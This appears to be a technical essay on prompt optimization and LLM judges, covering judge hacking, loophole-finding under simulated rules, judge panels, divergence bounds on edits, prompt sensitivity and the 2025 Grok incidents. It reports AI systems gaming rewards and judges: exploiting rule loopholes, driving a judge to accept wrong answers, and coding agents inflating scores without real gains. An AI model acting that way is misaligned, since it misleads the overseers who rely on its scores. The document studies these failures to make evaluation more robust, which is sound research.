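Researchers documented related failures in 2024, with models that are now old. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was both author and judge through five rounds of revision. A separate copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to those of human readers. The gap between the judge and the humans also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Much of the inflation in the judge's scores therefore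 came from the conversation it shared with the author. The inflation was smaller with GPT-4, and human readers also rated GPT-4's later drafts more highly. A prompt optimizer's judge normally sees each answer without any earlier conversation, so a shared conversation is unlikely to mislead it.

Pan and colleagues contrast their result with one from the same year by another group, led by Alexander Pan. That group had a model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic, as measured with simulated readers. This can happen even if the engagement score is accurate, because toxicity is a side effect that the score isn't meant to measure.

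Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared prompt-based search with reinforcement learning in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated sets of rules and a simulator that scored any plan a model proposed. For 32 of these sets, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40 had planted loopholes, half in realistic institutions and half in invented worlds. They instructed the model to score well under the rules and did not mention loopholes.

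In one environment, the score rewarded travellers for reaching their destination cheaply. A model trained by reinforcement learning proposed "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a flight that continues beyond the real destination, then skips the last leg. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the ticket's final destination. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments that Liu and colleagues had removed.

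The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of rollouts. "Repeated prompting" gives the model a growing list of loopholes already closed. EvoPrompt keeps a population of candidates and has a language model combine and alter them.

| Method | Real rules | Planted, realistic setting | Planted, invented setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
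| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real rules, and 90.85% of its strategies matched a real amendment, compared with 78.73% for EvoPrompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weight updates, which kept moving the search into weaknesses it had not yet tried. With planted loopholes, EvoPrompt did about as well as reinforcement learning in the realistic setting and better in the invented one. So a search can find many exploitable errors without changing the model's weights, especially when a rule has one obvious gap.

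These results apply only indirectly to system prompts, because the experiment counted the loopholes each method found and did not test whether a saved prompt would carry a loophole over to new tasks. The experiment also relied on a language model to decide whether a strategy matched an amendment, although that model agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines how quickly training against a fixed judge leads it to accept wrong answers. The experiments used GRPO to train models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. With one judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 training steps, while the share that were correct fell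 from 33% to 25%. After about 26 steps, or roughly 1,650 scored answers, the judge was accepting more than half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. That number is within the range of rollouts that GEPA used in the earlier comparisons, but GRPO changes the model's weights, and a prompt optimizer may exploit a judge faster or slower.

Wang also trained the models with a reward for correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the training method could teach it some mathematics when the reward was right. The smaller model still showed no clear gain, so the judge may not have been the only reason it failed to improve.

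Evaluators that run code instead of asking a language model have exploitable errors too. *SpecBench* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reproduces an earlier study in which Bingchen Zhao and three colleagues had agents repeatedly optimize programs using feedback from running them. The measured score improved without any improvement on the real task in 73.8% of the graphics-processor code optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimizations. These agents edited programs, so the percentages are not estimates for prompt optimization.

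Gains against one judge can also hold up under other judges. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) presents a prompt optimizer, PDO, that used Llama 3.3 both to guide the search and to score the results on a question-answering dataset. To check whether the prompts had just adapted to that judge, the study took ten prompts from PDO and ten from a rival optimizer and had judges from other model families rescore the same saved answers. PDO stayed ahead with every judge. Its lead under Llama 3.3 had been modest, 4.68 points to 4.50. The check makes it less likely that PDO won by exploiting a quirk of Llama 3.3, but it can't rule out a preference that all the judges share.

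### Repairing the judge

The owner of a judge that rewards the wrong things can try to correct it, as Wahi did with the code-quality judge, which was too generous. The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never released it. A human expert gave the service 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library whose code contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Since the judge had assessed the relevant code and reached the wrong conclusion, telling it to check the code more carefully would probably not have helped.

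Six rounds of changes gave the following results on 54 software directories. Agreement is the share of directories where the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating.

| Round | What changed | Exact matches | Agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (original rubric) | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A limit on the score for memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
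| 4 | Added reasoning steps to verify findings | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A limit on the score for event subscriptions left open | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | The rationale comes before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the content of the instructions did not improve agreement. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and had the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after it. A language model generates each token from the text before it, so in the old order the rationale could only justify a score that was already there. In the new order, the score follows from the reasoning. Wahi concludes, as a rule of thumb, that an output format removes a choice from the judge, which may ignore the advice in a rubric.

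The improvement from 42.6% to 51.9% is less solid than it looks. It amounts to five more matching directories than in round 5 and only three more than with the original rubric, and each round ran once. Engineers had supplied only 15 of the 54 reference ratings and a model had supplied the rest, so a judge could also gain matches by rating more like that model, without rating more like an engineer.

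The judge agreed with human ratings on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80%). With the same prompt, it matched the ratings for 28 of the 54 directories in the full set (51.9%). If the 15 were the ones the engineers had rated, the judge matched only 16 of the remaining 39. Wahi interprets the drop as overfitting to the tuning cases. It could also reflect the change from human to model-made ratings, and the reported figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

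Other kinds of repair may work better than rewriting a rubric. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers added human-scored examples to a judge's prompt. They drew the examples from 20 of their 30 scored samples and tested the judge on the other 10. Its average alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The examples reduced but did not remove a bias in the judge's completeness scores, where disagreements fell from seven to five. Ten samples are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the result is some evidence that changing a judge's prompt can help.

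A more accurate judge also takes more optimization to exploit. In Wang's experiments, when a 7-billion-parameter judge replaced the 3-billion-parameter one from the same family, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose only from 47% to 58%, while accuracy stayed at 33%. The number of steps before the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected increased from about 26 to an estimated 192, which is longer than most runs. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be harder to exploit. Size alone was a poor predictor, because judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended up accepting very different shares of wrong answers.

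A fix that targets the wording of an exploit can leave its cause in place. Liu and colleagues added a rule against each successful strategy, then continued training. When they extended this process from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments, the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many of the later strategies used the same mechanism as an earlier one, adapted to the wording of the new rules. Similarly, if the fictional company told the judge to ignore policy section numbers, the optimizer might switch to other official-sounding vocabulary. The judge would need a way to check whether the explanation was sound.

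### Using several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose there are m judges, each with errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² × (1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m).

Using nine judges reduces the variance to a ninth of a single judge's if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are identical (ρ = 1). For any ρ above zero, adding judges cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

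*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

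On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels. Kohli studied fixed questions without an optimizer, and people often disagree about the answers to such questions. The figures therefore show how much the models' errors overlap, but not how reliable a panel's scores would be if prompts were optimized against it.

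Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, address the search itself. They analyse best-of-n selection among K candidate answers, with the panel's average as the score. If the panel's errors are roughly bell-shaped with variance v, then on average the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

b + √(2v ln K),

where b is any constant error that applies to all the candidates alike. The constant doesn't affect which candidate wins. The other term grows with the number of candidates, though slowly, because a longer search has more chances to find an answer that the judges overrate.

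A rough calculation combines the two results. With a single judge, the growing term is 2.15σ for 10 candidates and 3.03σ for 100. A panel of nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 reduces the figure for 100 candidates to 2.05σ. By this measure, a search through 100 candidates scored by nine judges is about as exposed to error as a search through 10 candidates scored by one, so a longer search can cancel the panel's benefit.

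The formula also covers searches that respond to earlier scores, if the errors still satisfy its assumptions given all the prompts and scores so far. A prompt optimizer can easily break this condition. Once it has learned which phrases the judges overrate, its next candidates will tend to contain those phrases and score too high.

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five judges on 120 mathematics problems, choosing among up to 32 answers to each. Five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also overstated quality by 0.107 less on the study's scale, which was a much clearer effect. None of the more complicated ways of combining the judges' scores selected reliably better answers than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so the size of these benefits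 may not carry over to stronger systems.

Disagreement between judges does little to reveal the errors that matter most in a search. Suppose all five judges on a panel score an explanation 0.2 points too high because it contains policy vocabulary. The judges would agree as closely as before, and their scores would be the same as if the explanation really were 0.2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can tell the two cases apart without further assumptions. The fictional company would need evidence from outside the panel, such as its lawyers' own reading of the answers.

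## Limiting edits: why short text can change behaviour a great deal

An owner who can't remove every error from an evaluator can still limit how far the optimizer moves from the starting prompt. The easiest limit to impose is an edit budget, which caps how much text may change, counted in edits, examples or tokens. Reinforcement learning often limits outputs instead, by penalizing the model as its outputs drift from those of the original model. Only the limit on outputs has a mathematical guarantee, and it is a modest one.

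### Measuring a change in behaviour

Behavioural divergence is a measure of how much the distribution of outputs changes when one prompt replaces another. Wahi defines it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For a single input x,

KL(πₚ ‖ π₀) = Σ πₚ(y | x) × ln(πₚ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where the sum covers every possible output y and ln is the natural logarithm. The behavioural divergence d is the average of this quantity over the inputs the system will meet. It is zero if the two prompts give the same probabilities for every input, and positive otherwise.

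Suppose the fictional company's assistant could answer only "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and gave each answer half the time under the original prompt. If an edit raises the probability of "not acceptable" to 60% on every clause, then

d = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02.

If the edit raises it to 95%, d is about 0.49. The divergence is infinite if the edited prompt can produce an output that had zero probability under the original. This doesn't happen when the software samples from the model's full distribution, which gives every text a nonzero probability. But if the software always takes the most likely token, each input has only one possible output, and any changed answer makes d infinite.

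### A bound on the added proxy gap

A limit on d also limits how much an edit can widen the proxy gap. Let e(x, y) = R̂(x, y) − R(x, y) be the evaluator's error on one output. The gap g is the average of these errors, which we assume all lie within an interval of width M.

An edit changes the average error by moving probability from some outputs to others. The amount of probability it moves is called the total variation distance, TV. In the example above, the edit from 50% to 60% moves 0.10. In the worst case, all of this probability moves from outputs with the lowest error to outputs with the highest, so

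|g(πₚ) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × TV.

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(d/2). It applies here because both prompts face the same inputs, so d is also the KL divergence between the two joint distributions of inputs and outputs. Combining the two steps gives

|g(πₚ) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(d/2).

For example, M is 1 if a pass-or-fail judge sometimes passes unsound answers but never fails sound ones. With M = 1, the gap can change by at most 0.10 at a divergence of 0.02, and by at most 0.50 at a divergence of 0.5. The company's judge makes both kinds of mistake, so its errors range from −1 to 1 and M is 2, which doubles both limits.

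The bound also gives the minimum divergence needed for a given change in the gap. The edit about policy sections raised the company's gap by 0.29. If the judge's and lawyers' counts are representative, the edit's divergence was at least 0.042, however short the added sentence was.

The bound quickly becomes useless for long outputs. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives d = 2. With M = 1, the bound is then 1, which is the most the gap could change. Much of that divergence may come from wording changes that don't affect the score. The bound also limits only the change in the gap, not the errors the evaluator already made under the original prompt, and a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the task is done better.

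### Why an edit count is not enough

To use the bound, an owner needs to know d, which can't be calculated from the number of words edited because an edit's effect on the outputs depends on the model. Suppose the company's prompt includes the rule "If the policy does not settle the question, accept the clause." Replacing "accept" with "reject" could reverse the assistant's answer on every unclear clause, while adding three pages of company history might change almost nothing. As Wahi notes, a length limit leaves only finitely many possible prompts, but it doesn't usefully limit how differently they behave.

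An edit cap may not even limit the text much, because one edit can replace a large block and many small edits can add up over several rounds. And a short rule can still contain a specific test case's identifier. Wahi still considers edit budgets useful because they reduce how much evaluation-specific material an optimizer can insert in one round and make each change easier to review. He recommends recording the prompt's total length, the examples added, the cumulative change and any reuse of test content, and measuring how behaviour drifts on an independent set of inputs.

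To limit d itself, an owner would have to estimate it. They could run the edited prompt on a sample of inputs, compute the log-probability of each output under both prompts, and average the difference. This requires token probabilities, which companies that host models may not provide. The estimates can also be noisy and take a lot of compute when outputs are long. Many owners will therefore have to rely on a limit on text changes and some tests of behaviour.

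### Small divergence and large errors

Even an exact limit on d can allow a harmful edit and rule out a harmless one. Wahi shows this with a system that has three possible outputs. All three are worthless, so their true score is 0, but the evaluator wrongly gives output 2 a score of 1. The starting prompt produces each output a third of the time.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Divergence | Proxy gap |
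|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Distant prompt | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Nearby prompt | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The distant prompt makes the output that the evaluator overrates less likely, and the nearby prompt makes it more likely. If an optimizer can choose only between the starting prompt and the distant one, the largest possible gap is 1/3, which is the starting prompt's own gap. If it can choose only between the starting prompt and the nearby one, the largest is 0.4. A cap of 0.1 on divergence would reject the prompt that narrows the gap and allow the one that widens it. Task quality is zero throughout, so the example is about the evaluator's error, not a loss of quality.

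Quality does fall in a calculation with five outputs. The evaluator scores four of the outputs almost correctly, but gives 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and already the most common. The optimizer can choose only from prompts that shift probability by a limited amount along a fixed scale from a to e, and it picks the one with the highest proxy score.

| Output | True score | Proxy score | Probability at the start | Probability after the search |
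|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.160 | 0.005 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.035 | under 0.001 |
| e | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |

The search raises the proxy score from 0.751 to 0.870, while task quality falls from 0.309 to 0.042. The divergence is about 0.44, so the bound allows the gap between the two scores to grow by that much. The gap grows by 0.39, which is within the bound, but the bound does not prevent the loss of quality.

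The same family of prompts gives a good result with a different evaluator, one that overrates the rare outputs d and e. The search then moves further, to a divergence of about 1.22, but task quality nearly doubles to 0.603. The limit on the family helps here by keeping the search from concentrating on e, the output with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n selection with the same evaluator has no such limit, and with enough samples its quality falls to about 0.10. A limit therefore protects against evaluator errors on outputs the search can't concentrate on, but not against errors on outputs the system already produces often.

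Wahi constructed these distributions to make the arithmetic exact. He didn't run any language models, and he doesn't claim that real prompts shift probabilities this way. The examples prove that a small divergence can be harmful, but only experiments can show how much real prompts change behaviour.

### Early studies of formatting and wording

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that changes to a prompt can have large effects even when the task stays the same. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 multiply three-digit numbers. It was right 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, and 17% in words with alternating capitals. In another test, GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Its accuracy rose significantly when the prompt opened with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", a sentence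 that adds no information.

Some reported differences were much larger. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. Another study found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with the worst scoring 9.38%. A typical edit would have a smaller effect than these extremes.

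An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or toxic comments. Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, but accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. Most of the changes therefore cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some may be due to chance, because hosted models can vary between runs even when set to take the most likely token each time, as this one was.

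In Salinas and Morstatter's experiments, specifying an output format changed at least 10% of the answers. Accuracy was 78.5% with a prompt that requested JSON. When they turned on a setting that forces the model to produce valid JSON, accuracy fell to 73.2%, even though the number of edits to the prompt was zero.

### How far a few tokens can steer a model

The wording studies compared a limited number of variants, but Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for the short prompts with the greatest effect. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and searched for a string that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. For strings of three tokens or fewer, they built the string backwards from the target. For longer ones, they used the model's gradients to decide which tokens to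 swap.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested how often adding a few tokens to a passage could make a language model produce a chosen next token. With at most ten added tokens, the passage's real next token could be obtained in 97% of 5,000 cases, and any of the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. When the targets came from the entire vocabulary, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. But among the targets that were reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many added tokens as likely ones, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer. An output that is very rare under the original prompt may therefore be only a few added tokens away.

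These success rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed strings that work. But the experiments used small models from 2023 and controlled only one token of output. The search could also choose any string, including gibberish, whereas optimizers such as GEPA write mostly readable instructions. The study shows how much influence a short string can have, but a typical ten-token edit will have far less.

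Bhargava and colleagues also prove that a prompt's length limits its influence on a single self-attention head, a component of the network that combines information from different tokens. If the passage pushes the head's output too far from a target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The maximum distance that a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model, which has many heads in successive layers.

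### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 differently worded prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice sets, a common scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer. This method ignores what the model would write, so it can mark a model wrong even when the model would have written the correct answer in another form.

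With this method, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. Model rankings also became much more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

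Rule-based scoring did not always cause this problem. On a set of mathematics questions, software that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the LLM judge's. Hua and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overstated prompt sensitivity, and their evidence is strong for average scores on questions with known answers. Interpreting a figure like the 76-point gap therefore requires knowing how the study scored its answers.

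Despite this objection, individual answers do depend on the template. For each question set, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share of stable questions was 88% on short factual questions, 68% on mathematics and 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The software always chose the most likely token, so sampling doesn't explain the differences, though grading errors may explain a few.

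Hua and colleagues treat 73% as high agreement, which is reasonable for comparing the average accuracy of models. It is less reassuring for someone editing a prompt in use, because customers with particular kinds of question may start getting wrong answers while the average stays the same.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer models also respond to small changes, but the size of the effect varies a lot between studies. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in standard benchmarks while keeping the correct answers the same. The changes fell into four groups: typos and spacing errors, padding with characters such as quotation marks or newlines, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases of the question. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the worst variant in each group,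 averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Personas and similar additions are closest to what a prompt optimizer might write. They reduced Opus 4.5's performance much less than that of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model. But these figures are for changes to individual questions, and an edit to a standing instruction could have a larger or smaller effect. The figures are also for the worst variant in each group, so a typical variant would cause a smaller drop.

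A single change to the questions altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also separated the variation in correctness that came from some questions being consistently harder from the variation that came from models answering the same question correctly in some variants and incorrectly in others. For some models, the second source accounted for up to half of the variation. They ran each variant once, so this share includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit on the effect of the wording.

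Other tests found almost no effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from a law-school admission test with no system prompt, with an expert persona or with a constrained answer format. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 also stayed within 2 points across the conditions. Because nearly every answer was correct, a prompt could do little to raise the score, though a harmful one could still have lowered it. GPT-5 may also have been more stable than in *Brittlebench* because of its reasoning settings or because the changes were milder. An earlier test with only 77 questions had suggested that a small Llama-based model was sensitive to the prompt, but the larger test did not confirm this.

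The worked examples in a prompt can have a much larger effect. On one legal classification task in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), about half of the correct answers were "yes". GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time under a standard prompt with worked examples, and 45.5% of the time under a simpler prompt. The answers themselves changed, so crude scoring can't explain the difference. If the simpler prompt is the baseline, the change in the overall share of "yes" answers implies a divergence of at least 0.7. With M = 1, the bound would then allow the proxy gap to change by about 0.6. Two Claude models scored above 87% with the standard prompt on this and similar tasks, so the failure depended on the model as well as the text.

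Human judgments of a model can also change sharply with its prompt. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) describes Turing tests in which people talked with GPT-4.5 and another person and had to decide which was human. In some tests, GPT-4.5 had a 21-word system prompt telling it to convince the questioner that it was human. In others, it had a 187-word prompt that also described a personality and writing style. The longer prompt raised its success rate by 33.4 percentage points in one group of participants and 41.5 in another. This shows how much a paragraph can change the impression a model makes, although the difference between the prompts was large and deliberate, unlike a harmless-looking edit.

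### Instruction files for coding agents

Instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are a common form of persistent text. They typically describe a software project and give rules for working on it, and the agent loads them at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 tasks from less well-known projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no file, with a file generated by a language model or, where one existed, with the developers' file.

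The files had no significant effect on the share of tasks that the agents completed, compared with having no file. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the popular projects and by 2 points on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. But generated files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. The agents searched more files, ran more tests and took more steps.

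The agents also followed specific instructions closely. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of this difference may be because the projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. File length had no significant effect on the results, which is further evidence that the amount of text is a poor guide to its influence.

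*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) is a smaller study, with 17 tasks and 288 scored runs. Claude Code completed 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex completed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, so it can't rule out moderate effects on success.

One project's 248-word file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With this file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. Khatri found this pattern while exploring data from a handful of tasks, and it was not statistically significant. Codex showed no similar time saving.

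The evidence on cost is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding* (2026) compared the same tasks in the same projects with and without a file. According to Khatri, it found shorter running times and fewer output tokens with the files, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The studies used different agents and tasks, and a warning about slow tests will save time only in a project that has them. An optimizer that scored these files only by completed tasks would not penalize a file for making every task a fifth more expensive.

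## Predicting what an edit will do, and why prediction fails

Large effects from small edits do harm mostly because they are hard to predict. If the prompt's owner could foresee them, the owner could reject bad edits before running them. But a model's response depends not only on what an instruction means to a human reader, but also on what the text implies about who is speaking, the other instructions in the prompt, inputs the author never considered, and features of the text that mean nothing to people. In long tasks, slight changes at each step can also add up to a large one.

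### Text as evidence about the speaker

The most likely continuation of a text depends on who seems to be writing it and in what setting. A sentence in a system prompt therefore gives a language model both an instruction and evidence about the conversation. For example, an instruction not to fear causing offence permits blunt answers, but it also suggests a particular kind of speaker, and the model's output may come to resemble that speaker's in ways the instruction doesn't mention.

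In July 2025, a few lines about tone and style in a prompt had severe effects on Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Late on 7 July, a software update mistakenly added eleven outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. The next day, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without prompting from users. The underlying language model was not at fault. xAI switched the bot off after about 16 hours.

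Most of the added lines look harmless in xAI's statement, reposted on the web page *groks instructies*. They were instructions to answer in the language of the post, leave out links and make clear when Grok was guessing. xAI's engineers removed lines and ran other experiments, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was an instruction to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

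xAI concluded that the lines about tone and human-like replies led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly, and to reinforce leanings users had already introduced. In a thread full of hateful posts, a reply that matches the tone is hateful, and an engaging human reply would probably be hateful too. The lines were under the heading "Formatting", where a reviewer would expect only matters of style.

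This explanation fits the idea that a model treats text as evidence about the expected speaker, but it doesn't prove it. xAI published no figures for the individual lines, did not report whether any one of them would have been enough, and had an interest in blaming a software mistake. Its experiments do correct an earlier guess. Before xAI's statement appeared, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to a different line as a likely influence. That line, which xAI had recently added to Grok's public instructions, encouraged politically incorrect claims. The guess was reasonable given the published text, but outsiders couldn't see the lines that xAI later identified.

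A model can also draw conclusions about its role without being told to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the newer Grok 4 often consulted the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, on sensitive subjects, although its official instructions didn't tell it to. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it identified itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, and announced that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

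### Position and priority

Two sensible instructions can conflict on particular inputs. Suppose the fictional company's prompt tells the assistant to accept a clause when the policy doesn't settle the question. The optimizer then adds an instruction to begin every explanation by naming the policy section the clause deviates from. If the policy doesn't cover a clause, there is no section to name. The assistant might accept the clause and ignore the new rule, or it might cite a vaguely related section and reject the clause, and reading the two instructions isn't enough to predict which it will do.

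Wahi had to resolve a conflict of this kind in the four cases that timed out after the agents lost their file tools. The optimizer appended a plainly worded instruction not to call file tools when they were unavailable. Two of the cases then finished, but the other two kept timing out. The same section of the prompt still opened with an emphatic command to read a reference file before proceeding.

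The next version of the override was at the top of the section, above the old command, and included a statement that it took priority over any instruction to retrieve files. All four cases passed. Wahi concludes that a rule's position can matter about as much as its content, and that a rule added at the end doesn't reliably override an earlier one.

The experiment doesn't isolate position, however, because the successful version also claimed explicit priority, prohibited retries and told the agent to analyse the supplied text instead. The emphatic command more likely outweighed the polite override than took effect first, as Wahi suggests when he says the agent started the tool call before it reached the appended override. A language model normally receives the whole prompt before it generates its first token. Moving the original override to the top unchanged would have tested the effect of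 position alone, though only weakly with four cases.

Reordering worked examples can also change accuracy. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, cite an earlier study in which reordering alone changed accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Conflicts become harder to find as an optimizer adds rules. A prompt with 10 rules has 45 pairs that might conflict, and a prompt with 30 rules has 435. Many conflicts arise only on particular inputs, so someone who reads only the latest edit can easily miss them.

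### Inputs nobody tested

People usually write a general rule with a few cases in mind, but the model applies it to every input. An instruction to reflect a post's tone works well when the post is a joke or a polite question, but Grok received the same instruction in threads that contained hate speech.

Testing reduces this problem only to the extent that the test cases resemble the inputs that cause trouble. According to xAI's statement, the company normally tests the bot's specialized prompt against the range of personas found on X before a release. After the incident, it also simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Those simulations could check the fix, but xAI could build them only because the failures had already happened in public.

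Rare inputs are easy to miss even in a representative test. Suppose a new rule mishandles one clause in every 1,000. A random sample of 100 clauses has about a 90% chance of containing none that the rule mishandles (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), but if the assistant reviews 50,000 clauses a year, it will mishandle about 50. The test would probably give the optimizer no reason to reject the rule, and a person reading the rule would have to imagine the unusual clause to notice the problem.

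Some inputs are so odd that few prompt authors would think of them. The question "What is your surname?" caused trouble for Grok 4, which has no surname. According to the explanation Willison quotes, the model searched the internet, which is a sensible way to find most missing facts, and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

### Thresholds and long tasks

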